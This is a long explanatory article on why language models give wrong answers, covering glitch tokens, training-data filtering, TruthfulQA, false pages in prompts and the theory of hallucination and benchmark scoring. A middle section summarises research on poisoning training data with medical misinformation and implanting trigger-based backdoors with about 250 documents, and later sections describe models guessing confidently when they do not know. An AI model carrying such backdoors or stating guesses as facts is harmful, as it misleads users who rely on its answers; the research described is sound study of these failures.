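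The researchers also tried to infer the contents of the training data from the vocabulary. They estimate that pages related to one adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, though they call this speculation. The estimate is also uncertain because a vocabulary reflects the sample used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. If OpenAI filtered out spam between building the tokeniser and training the model, the vocabulary would look just as polluted, and the model would have learned even less about those tokens.

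### One word, many encodings

A tokeniser always cuts the same text in the same way, but other token sequences can spell that text too. If a vocabulary contains "berry", "b" and "erry", the word "berry" can be encoded as one token or as two. A word of n letters has n−1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not be a cut, so the word has up to 2^(n−1) encodings. "Cat" has up to four: cat, c|at, ca|t and c|a|t.

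If a single token causes the misreading, encoding the same text differently should help. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models in *GlitchPatch*. In their example, a model asked about "fortawesome", which is one token, described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. For each faulty token, the researchers searched for a sequence of other tokens that spelled the same string and that the model handled well, then substituted it in the input without changing the model.

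The substitution repaired 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average. Tang and colleagues counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and 12 to 20% of each vocabulary met that definition. Shorter tokens make spelling easier anyway, so the fairer figure is for tokens that the models could not repeat, of which 82.2% were repairable. The results depended heavily on the choice of encoding. In two models, undoing only the last merge repaired 37% and 41% of the faulty tokens. It also damaged some good ones, because a tokeniser that can no longer form "rastructure" cannot form "Infrastructure" either. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so newer models may still have the problem.

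Models generally perform well on encodings they never saw in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks in randomly chosen encodings. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. All three still wrote their answers in standard tokens. Models with only pretraining produced garbled text, apparently because they treated the odd encoding as misspelling and continued in the same style.

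### Edits that change only the tokens

Models sometimes produce non-standard encodings themselves. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, studied more than 11,000 word replacements by open models with 0.27 to 30 billion parameters. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told the models to replace those words and leave everything else alone. Sometimes the output contained the original word, but in different tokens. "Unbelievable", for example, could go in as one token and come out as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit, and argue that the model treats the word as replaced because the token IDs have changed.

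The experiment did not measure belief, and simpler explanations fit the results. The model may have just copied the word, and copying alone can change the token, because many vocabularies have one token for "February" and another for "February" with a space in front. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, but if the model drops the brackets, it writes the word with a space and so uses the other token. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these largely to such pairs. In their example the space disappears instead, so dropped brackets may not explain every case.

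Random sampling could explain many of the rest. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens. For example, the software may draw "un", which could begin "unlikely", and the model may then complete the word it has just read, producing "unbelievable" in three tokens. Common words usually have the shortest possible encoding already, so any other encoding is nearly always longer. In Gemma3-4B, 19.7% of phantom edits used more tokens than the original and only 2.3% used fewer.

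When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, these edits fell to between 0 and 5% of cases, and the models replaced more words successfully. They conclude that the models were already able to replace the words, but blocking the tokens that spell the old word forces a model to write something else, whatever caused the copying. The results of Zheng and colleagues are also evidence against the stronger reading, that models mistake a new encoding for a new word, because such models should have done much worse on the benchmarks.

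A control could settle much of this by giving the same models the same bracketed articles with an instruction to copy the words. If the tokens changed just as often, a mistaken belief about editing could not be the reason. Repeating the experiment with greedy decoding would remove the random draw.

### Testing a suspicious word

The quickest test is to ask the model to repeat a string exactly. Land and Bartolo put suspicious strings into a Python list of "passwords" and asked the model to move each one to its own line without changing it. They sometimes added a label in front of the string, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even with ordinary tokens. Equally obscure strings made of ordinary tokens serve as a comparison, and testing the same string on a model with a different tokeniser can show whether the string itself is hard to repeat.

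The next step is to check how the word splits into tokens, which many tokeniser tools show. The word needs to be entered with its original spaces and punctuation, since these can change the split. A single long token for an obscure string is suspicious, but this fault is unlikely if the word splits into several common tokens.

If the model's weights are open, one can also compare the token's embedding with those of unused tokens. A short embedding is further evidence of a problem with the token, but a long one does not rule a problem out, as the Chinese phrases in gpt-oss show.

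The most informative test is to encode the same string differently, because only the tokens change. Zheng and colleagues applied this test to the errors in arithmetic and letter counting. When they grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. When they gave every letter its own token, the model's accuracy in counting letters rose only from 66.5% to 73.5%. So for this model, the way text is split into tokens explains much of the difficulty with arithmetic but little of the difficulty with counting letters.

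A failure under the new encoding is harder to interpret, because the model may just handle unfamiliar splits badly. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the ability to handle such splits varies by language, so a result for English may not hold for Abkhaz. Users of closed models can usually send only text, not token numbers, so they have to change the string itself. For instance, they might add a space to "fortawesome", but the space may also change how the model interprets the word.

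## How do false, outdated and filtered documents become wrong answers?

A model can process a question correctly and still give a false answer because of the documents it was trained on. Those documents may repeat an error, the page with the right answer may be missing from them, or the answer may have changed since they were collected. Developers apply general rules to hundreds of millions of documents rather than checking each one, and any of these rules can favour a false answer over the true one.

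### Decisions about the training data

Developers can only collect what people have published. If the only accessible page about a bridge is a travel blog with the wrong year, the model has nothing better to learn from. Coverage also differs by language. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues tested 12 open models on professionally translated questions about common misconceptions. The models did best in English and worst in Basque. This may be because the web has far less text in Basque, but the models may also have understood the Basque questions less well.

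Filters then remove much of what developers collect, usually without any test of truth. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing 14 million documents from a public collection of 553 million. One standard filter gives higher scores to documents that resemble posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a set of sample answers for chatbots. Another, as used in this comparison, kept documents in the middle range of perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a small model to predict. Both filters could keep a fluent travel blog that gives the wrong year and remove a dry register of bridges.

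Developers judge a filter by the model trained on the text it selects. Meng and colleagues trained small models on each selection, then measured how well they predicted other text from the same collection and performed on 22 standard tasks. As in pretraining, a model improves its prediction score by matching the text, including its errors. The researchers also had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, count the false claims and reasoning steps in some documents. Selection rules based on these counts gave the best prediction scores, but by a tiny margin, and better prediction does not mean that the trained models made fewer false statements.

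Any selection can also lose facts by accident. The 14 million documents were about 2.6% of the collection. If a developer picked that share at random, a fact on three pages would be lost with probability 0.974³, or about 92%. A fact on 100 pages would be lost only about 7% of the time. Large commercial models probably use a much bigger share of the available text, but obscure facts are still the most likely to be lost.

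Removing duplicates stops a copied error from gaining influence with every copy. But deduplication software mostly looks for matching text, so rewritten copies can survive. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in tools that remove test questions from training data, which are easily defeated by paraphrase or translation. Deduplication can also lose a correction. If a website changes 1930 to 1931 and nothing else, the two versions of the page are near-duplicates, and the software may keep the old one.

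Weighting means showing the model some sources more often than others. Suppose two ordinary pages correctly date a bridge to 1931 and one encyclopaedia page wrongly dates it to 1930. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give 1931 a probability of 67%. If the developer trusts the encyclopaedia and includes its page four times, the probability of 1931 falls to 33%, and the model's most likely answer becomes 1930, which is wrong.

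A model's training text contains nothing written after its cut-off date, but its answers can be out of date even about earlier changes. Suppose a mayor leaves office after eight years, three months before the cut-off, and pages naming whoever is mayor at the time appear at a steady rate. Then 96 of 99 months' worth of pages, or 97%, name the old mayor. The model will probably give the old name even though the new one is in its training text.

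A growing share of web text comes from language models. If a chatbot invents an opening year and someone publishes it, the next model may learn it as a fact. Training on model-written text may also make models lose rare facts. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which a model trained this way learned a narrower range of things and gradually lost the rare cases.

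### Misconceptions and the TruthfulQA test

Some false answers are so common in human writing that a model that learns its training text well should repeat them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these imitative falsehoods, and wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to provoke them, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

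The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model scored 17% lower than one a sixtieth of its size.

Part of this gap could come from the scoring, which counts "No comment" as truthful. Small models often gave uninformative answers, and even the best GPT-3 result drops to 21% if answers must be informative as well as true. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot gain by saying little.

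Lin and colleagues had also dropped many of the questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The 58% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary use, and the remaining questions might have exploited some other weakness of large models. To check whether the wording caused the errors, they wrote questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on these, which supports the imitation account. The evidence is still indirect, since it comes from the models' answers and not from a search of their training text.

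Later models no longer score worse on TruthfulQA as they get larger. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new two-choice version. Scores appear to rise with size even for models without post-training. But at a given level of general ability, chat models score well above models with only pretraining, so post-training probably explains much of the improvement.

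High TruthfulQA scores have become harder to interpret because the answer options contain clues to which is correct. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without using the question. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% on it with a classifier that was not given the question, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier used six surface features, such as answer length and hedging words. The most useful was the number of negations, since the right response to a misconception is often that nothing happens.

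These results show only that a model could exploit the clues. In tests by the benchmark's creators, nearly all models did better with two options than with the original larger set, which would be odd if they relied on spotting paraphrases. The questions have also been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* cites evidence that they have leaked into training data. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. A good TruthfulQA score is now weak evidence that a model resists misconceptions outside the test.

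### Adding and removing documents about a fact

Showing that documents cause an answer requires changing the documents and training the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with two OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training text and saved intermediate versions are public. They found facts, such as the capital of a country, that a model first got right partway through training and still got right later. For each fact, they went back to the last version saved before the model got it right, changed the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training.

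The researchers first replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", which was 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple rule that always gives the most common answer of the right type. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44% of the text. Accuracy on facts they had not targeted barely changed.

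The opposite change also only partly worked. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents that mentioned both halves of a fact to an earlier point in training, the models learned more of those facts early, but not all of them.

For exam-style questions, which often have no two names to search for, the researchers used a keyword search and replaced about 1,000 of the best-matching documents per question. The table gives accuracy on questions that the original model had learned during that stretch:

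| Question set | Model | Same documents again | Matching documents replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Even when trained again on the same documents in the same order, the models missed some questions they had previously answered correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable noise from spreading the training over many processors, and they repeated each run three or five times to allow for it.

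The models learned facts after the matching documents were removed, possibly because they had been trained on the same facts earlier or had combined hints from several documents. The searches were also imprecise. Only a fraction of the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact answered the question. For example, a page about a cycling race can mention both France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital.

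The experiments covered true facts and short stretches of early training, so they do not show what the finished models would have known. But the training algorithm treats false sentences the same way as true ones, so deleting the travel blog would probably make a model less likely to answer 1930, though it might still do so.

### How little false text is enough?

Small amounts of false text in training data can measurably increase a model's errors. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one in every 100,000 tokens of The Pile, a public training collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to pass on medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful answers. This was measured with prompts designed to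 provoke such answers, so the effect on ordinary questions may differ.

The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, 81.3% of the answers this check flagged were harmful, and the rest were false alarms.

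Another 2025 result often appears alongside this one but concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, summarise joint work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters, although the larger model learned from more than 20 times as much text. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the documents' share of the training data as 0.00016%.

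The experiment implanted a tendency to produce gibberish and did not make any model believe or repeat a false claim. False claims are probably harder to implant. An unusual trigger hardly occurs elsewhere in the training text, so nothing contradicts the 250 documents that contain it, whereas a false capital of France would be contradicted by a vast number of pages that name Paris. A handful of false documents might be enough for a small bridge described on only three pages, but neither study tested this.

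### False pages in the prompt

A search tool can add pages about events after the cut-off date to the prompt, but an error on one of those pages can reach the answer even if it was never in the training data.

Sadi and colleagues tested how readily small models repeat such an error. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version ("Sydney") among true but unrelated statements in a text of 9 or 31 lines. Most of the models use attention, the standard way for a language model to draw on earlier parts of a text. Others, called Mamba, instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Five pairs of models had learned from the same data and differed mainly in which of these mechanisms they used.

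In the 31-line texts, the attention model with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the false statement 95.5% of the time, and its Mamba counterpart did so 76.3% of the time. The attention models repeated false statements even when they could answer correctly without the text. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer for 106 of the 111 facts without any text, but repeated the false version in at least 99% of cases. Mamba-1.4B repeated the false statement least often, at 29.4%, and mostly gave the same answer as it did without the text.

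The prompts explain much of why the models followed the false text. Each prompt began with two worked examples that instructed the model to answer only from the text, so a model that answered "Sydney" was following instructions. The models were also small and had no post-training. The experiment shows that a model's design affects how often a false line becomes a false answer, but it doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot would follow a bad page instead of its own knowledge.

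### Propaganda or thin coverage?

Some publishers may put false pages online so that chatbots will find them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, argued in March 2025 that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda publishes in bulk largely for this purpose. When NewsGuard tested leading chatbots, they often repeated false stories that the network had spread.

Alyukov and colleagues disputed this explanation later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their audit, chatbots rarely repeated such claims or cited the network. Most of the citations they found concerned narrow topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", gaps in reliable coverage, not because anyone has successfully manipulated the models.

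The audits used different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard based its questions on false stories that the network was known to have spread, and searches on those topics are the most likely to return the network's pages. This is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can fail, but it is little help in estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem.

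The explanations are also compatible, because seeding is about why a publisher puts the pages online and a data void is about why they reach an answer. A network could flood the web to influence chatbots and succeed only on topics nobody else has written about. The concentration on obscure topics favours the data-void explanation of the answers, but we can't infer from it what the publisher intended.

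A better test would follow the same questions over time. If chatbots stop repeating a story once reputable outlets have covered it, even though the network's pages are still online, the lack of coverage was probably the main problem. If they keep repeating it, the number of false pages may matter too. The experimenter would also need to run the questions with web search off, because any false claim that remains can't have come from a freshly fetched page.

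### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Where the training text is public, the most direct check is to search it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in answers from the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training text. If an answer contains "opened to traffic in 1930" and the tool finds that phrase in a travel blog, the blog is a plausible source, but the model may have learned the year from a page with different wording, which an exact search would miss.

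Searching for the right answer also helps. Someone investigating the bridge could search for its name with 1930 and then with 1931, and check which of the resulting pages give an opening date. If several pages give the right year, missing data is not the problem. If none does, and the developer has also released the unfiltered text, searching that text can show whether a filter removed the page or nobody collected it.

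Influence functions estimate how much each training document changed a particular answer. They require a lot of computation for large models, so they have to be approximated. Nadkarni and colleagues cite studies in which influence functions sometimes did no better than a keyword search at finding relevant documents, or gave high scores to documents that did not contain the fact in the answer.

One can test for outdated knowledge by switching off web search and asking about facts that changed on known dates, such as who led a country or which version of a program was the latest. The most recent change the model gets right shows roughly how up to date it is on that subject. It may be more up to date on national politics than on a town council. Asking for the mayor "in June 2025" as well as the "current" mayor helps distinguish missing knowledge from a mistake about today's date. If the model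 answers the dated question correctly but names the old mayor as the current one, it has information about the change and is probably wrong about the date.

Comparing answers with and without a trusted document works for closed models too. If the model answers 1930 on its own but gives the correct year, 1931, with the local history page in the prompt, it can use the right information but did not produce it from training. If it answers 1931 on its own and 1930 after a web search, a fetched page is the likely cause. If it answers 1930 even with the right page, the fault is probably in how it reads the page or the question. As a control, one can change the year on the page to an invented one. If the model repeats the invented year, it is copying from the page, so its correct answer with the real page does not show that it can judge sources.

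When the training data are secret, none of these tests can show why the model lacked the right answer. The page with the right answer may never have been collected, a filter may have removed it, fifty copies of an error may have outweighed it, or it may have been in the training data without the model learning from it. All four can lead to the same answer, "1930". Outsiders cannot count the pages on each side or check whether test questions leaked into the data. They also cannot repeat the training without a suspicious document, which is the only direct way to find out whether it affected the answer.

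## Why does a model guess when it does not know?

A model that lacks the right answer often guesses instead of abstaining. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The final version of that paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and opens with three wrong expansions that chatbots gave for "PGGB", which can stand for "Production Guild of Great Britain". Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, pretraining leads models to make some false statements. They also argue that the usual way of scoring models then discourages them from answering "I don't know".

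### From judging statements to writing them

The proof connects writing valid statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide the set of all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume the training text contains no errors. They define a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random.

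A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to any text. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of errors. If the model gives a text a probability above the threshold, it counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the threshold rule misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
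- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the source of the training text.

Suppose the texts are statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, each of whom comes up equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 600 birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 400 people. The threshold rule accepts the 600 true statements the model has learned and rejects everything else, including the other 400 true statements. It misclassifies 40% of the true half of the test and none of the false half, so err_iiv is 20%. Here |V|/|E| is about 0.3% and δ is zero, so at least 39.7% of the statements the model writes must be false. The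 actual figure is 39.9%, because a random date is right one time in 365.

The bound holds in this case because the 400 unlearned birthdays make up 40% of the source text. A calibrated model also gives 40% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true statements there are few and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 40% goes to false ones. A model may also give a false statement a probability above the threshold. That statement then adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but at most 1/(2|E|) to the test's, which explains the factor of 2.

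If the model put that 40% on "I don't know" instead, it would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ would rise to 40% and the bound would fall to zero. But the source text in this example never contains "I don't know", so pretraining would penalise the model for writing it. More generally, whenever δ is not zero, the model could predict the training text better by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make this easy improvement, which would keep δ small.

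This condition is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares only two totals. Even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training set. The number of missing facts is unknown, but a method Alan Turing devised gives an estimate. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times and those of two other people once each. One-off mentions make up 20% of the total, so the estimated probability that the next mention concerns someone new is also 20%. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

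Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training set answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should give a false birthday at least about 20% of the time. The correction terms matter unless N is very large. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million.

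The one-off facts matter because they indicate how many other birthdays the training set has missed. The formula does not imply that the model gets these one-off facts wrong, and the model may well remember a birthday from a single obituary. For national capitals, which all appear many times, sr is about zero and the formula gives no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to sr, so no one could prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

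Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in 2024, for a setting without prompts or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts each. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the models chose each item based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once, rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false facts in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false facts was lower than the singleton rate, but this fits the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

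They also fine-tuned larger models on short biographies and found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut the rate of false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The repetition deliberately miscalibrates the model by shifting probability towards facts it has learned well. Deduplication removes such repetition, so it may increase false statements. The study supports the theorem in small, controlled settings, but it was not a fully independent check, because its listed reviewers, "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, are evidently Kalai and Vempala.

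Earlier researchers had proposed rare training examples as one cause of hallucination, as the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues notes. The preprint's theorem adds a minimum error rate that holds even when the training text is free of errors.

### When the bounds fail

The bounds are weak for a poorly calibrated model. A program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that copies out a random document from an error-free training set. Pretraining does not produce these programs because both are bad at predicting text, but post-training could move a model in their direction. Kalai and colleagues write that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains where false statements come from without giving a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

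For the bound to be useful, there must also be many more errors than valid answers. For a yes-or-no question with one right answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which depends on how well a given type of model can judge answers. They illustrate it with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it gets at least half of these completions wrong.

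The rare-fact result also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no clue to another. Opening dates of bridges are less arbitrary than birthdays, since a model might narrow down the year from the building material or the history of the road. Better guesses would lower the minimum error rate.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, such as journals and personal websites, yet chatbots have often made up references that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

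Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid false statements. A model "innovates", in their terms, if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training text. Every model that hallucinates must innovate, because the framework treats everything in the training text as true. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate if true statements are rare among the unseen ones and the model cannot distinguish them from false ones. Suppose at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true and 30% of a model's output is new. Their bound then implies that, with 99% probability, at least 29.7% of the output is false.

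This result relies heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, where a model that has learned to add can write any number of new, true statements. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it is absent from Wikipedia.

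Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new text in the output closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

### Why "I don't know" loses points

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and state about 3,640 false dates, while a model that always abstains would score zero.

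Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has other models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. An abstention might get 3 or 4 points there, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

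| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Accuracy alone puts o4-mini two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Developers use such scores to choose between models, training data and methods, so they may prefer a version that guesses more.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues favour has long existed in human exams. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The average score for answering is then

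p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero only if p is greater than t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold t is 3/4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80% an answer is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 9 gives 90%, and no penalty gives 0%, which is ordinary accuracy. A model that gives 1931 a 45% chance as a bridge's opening year should answer under ordinary scoring and abstain if L is 1.

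Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise, a model cannot adjust to the penalty, and one that abstains more often can score below one that guesses more often just because its behaviour suits a different rule.

### Four models and a consistency check

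To test this proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, such as in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent, and otherwise abstains.

The article reports the share of correct answers and the share of correct minus wrong answers. The other figures in this table follow from those two, to within a point or two:

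| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to more than two-thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

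The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised these scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, which would give a developer a reason to adopt it. At zero penalty, however, the improvement came from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

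At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. For example, a model that gets 60% right and 25% wrong scores 0.60 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.15 at a penalty of 3. The models did respond to the stated rule. Kalai and colleagues report that abstentions rose with the threshold in all cases but one, but the increase was too small to prevent the negative scores.

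The newer figures here come from AA-Omniscience, a different benchmark of factual knowledge, and are reported second-hand by the website Live in the Future. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate cannot be a share of all questions. It is most likely the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The site gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All these models predate those of autumn 2026, and error rates on hard factual questions are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use.

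### Does scoring cause the guessing?

Scoring can't be the original cause, since the theorem predicts that pretraining alone produces false statements. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. It is still unclear how much less models would guess if developers changed their scoring.

The SimpleQA experiment applied different scoring rules to finished models, so it does not settle whether rewards during training cause guessing. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same material, rewarding both for correct answers but penalising only the second for errors. If the second copy guessed much less on new questions, the reward would be a cause. This is plausible because reinforcement learning that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" favours any guess that is sometimes right. But outsiders can't easily tell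 how often developers use such rewards, and other parts of training may also encourage guessing, such as fine-tuning on facts that the model had not already learned.

The differences between models are evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument, in which accuracy scores force developers to build models that guess. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Grok 4 on about 4%, although their developers face the same public benchmarks. Abstaining does lower a model's accuracy score, however. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 always to give its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Some developers have also begun to count errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" of correct minus wrong answers.

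A harder objection is that a model can respond well to a penalty only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. The negative scores suggest that poor estimates are part of the problem, since the models were given the rule and still answered too often. OpenAI replies that judging one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence. The consistency check partly supports this reply, because it removed many errors using only the model's own answers, which means the models had information they did not fully use by themselves.

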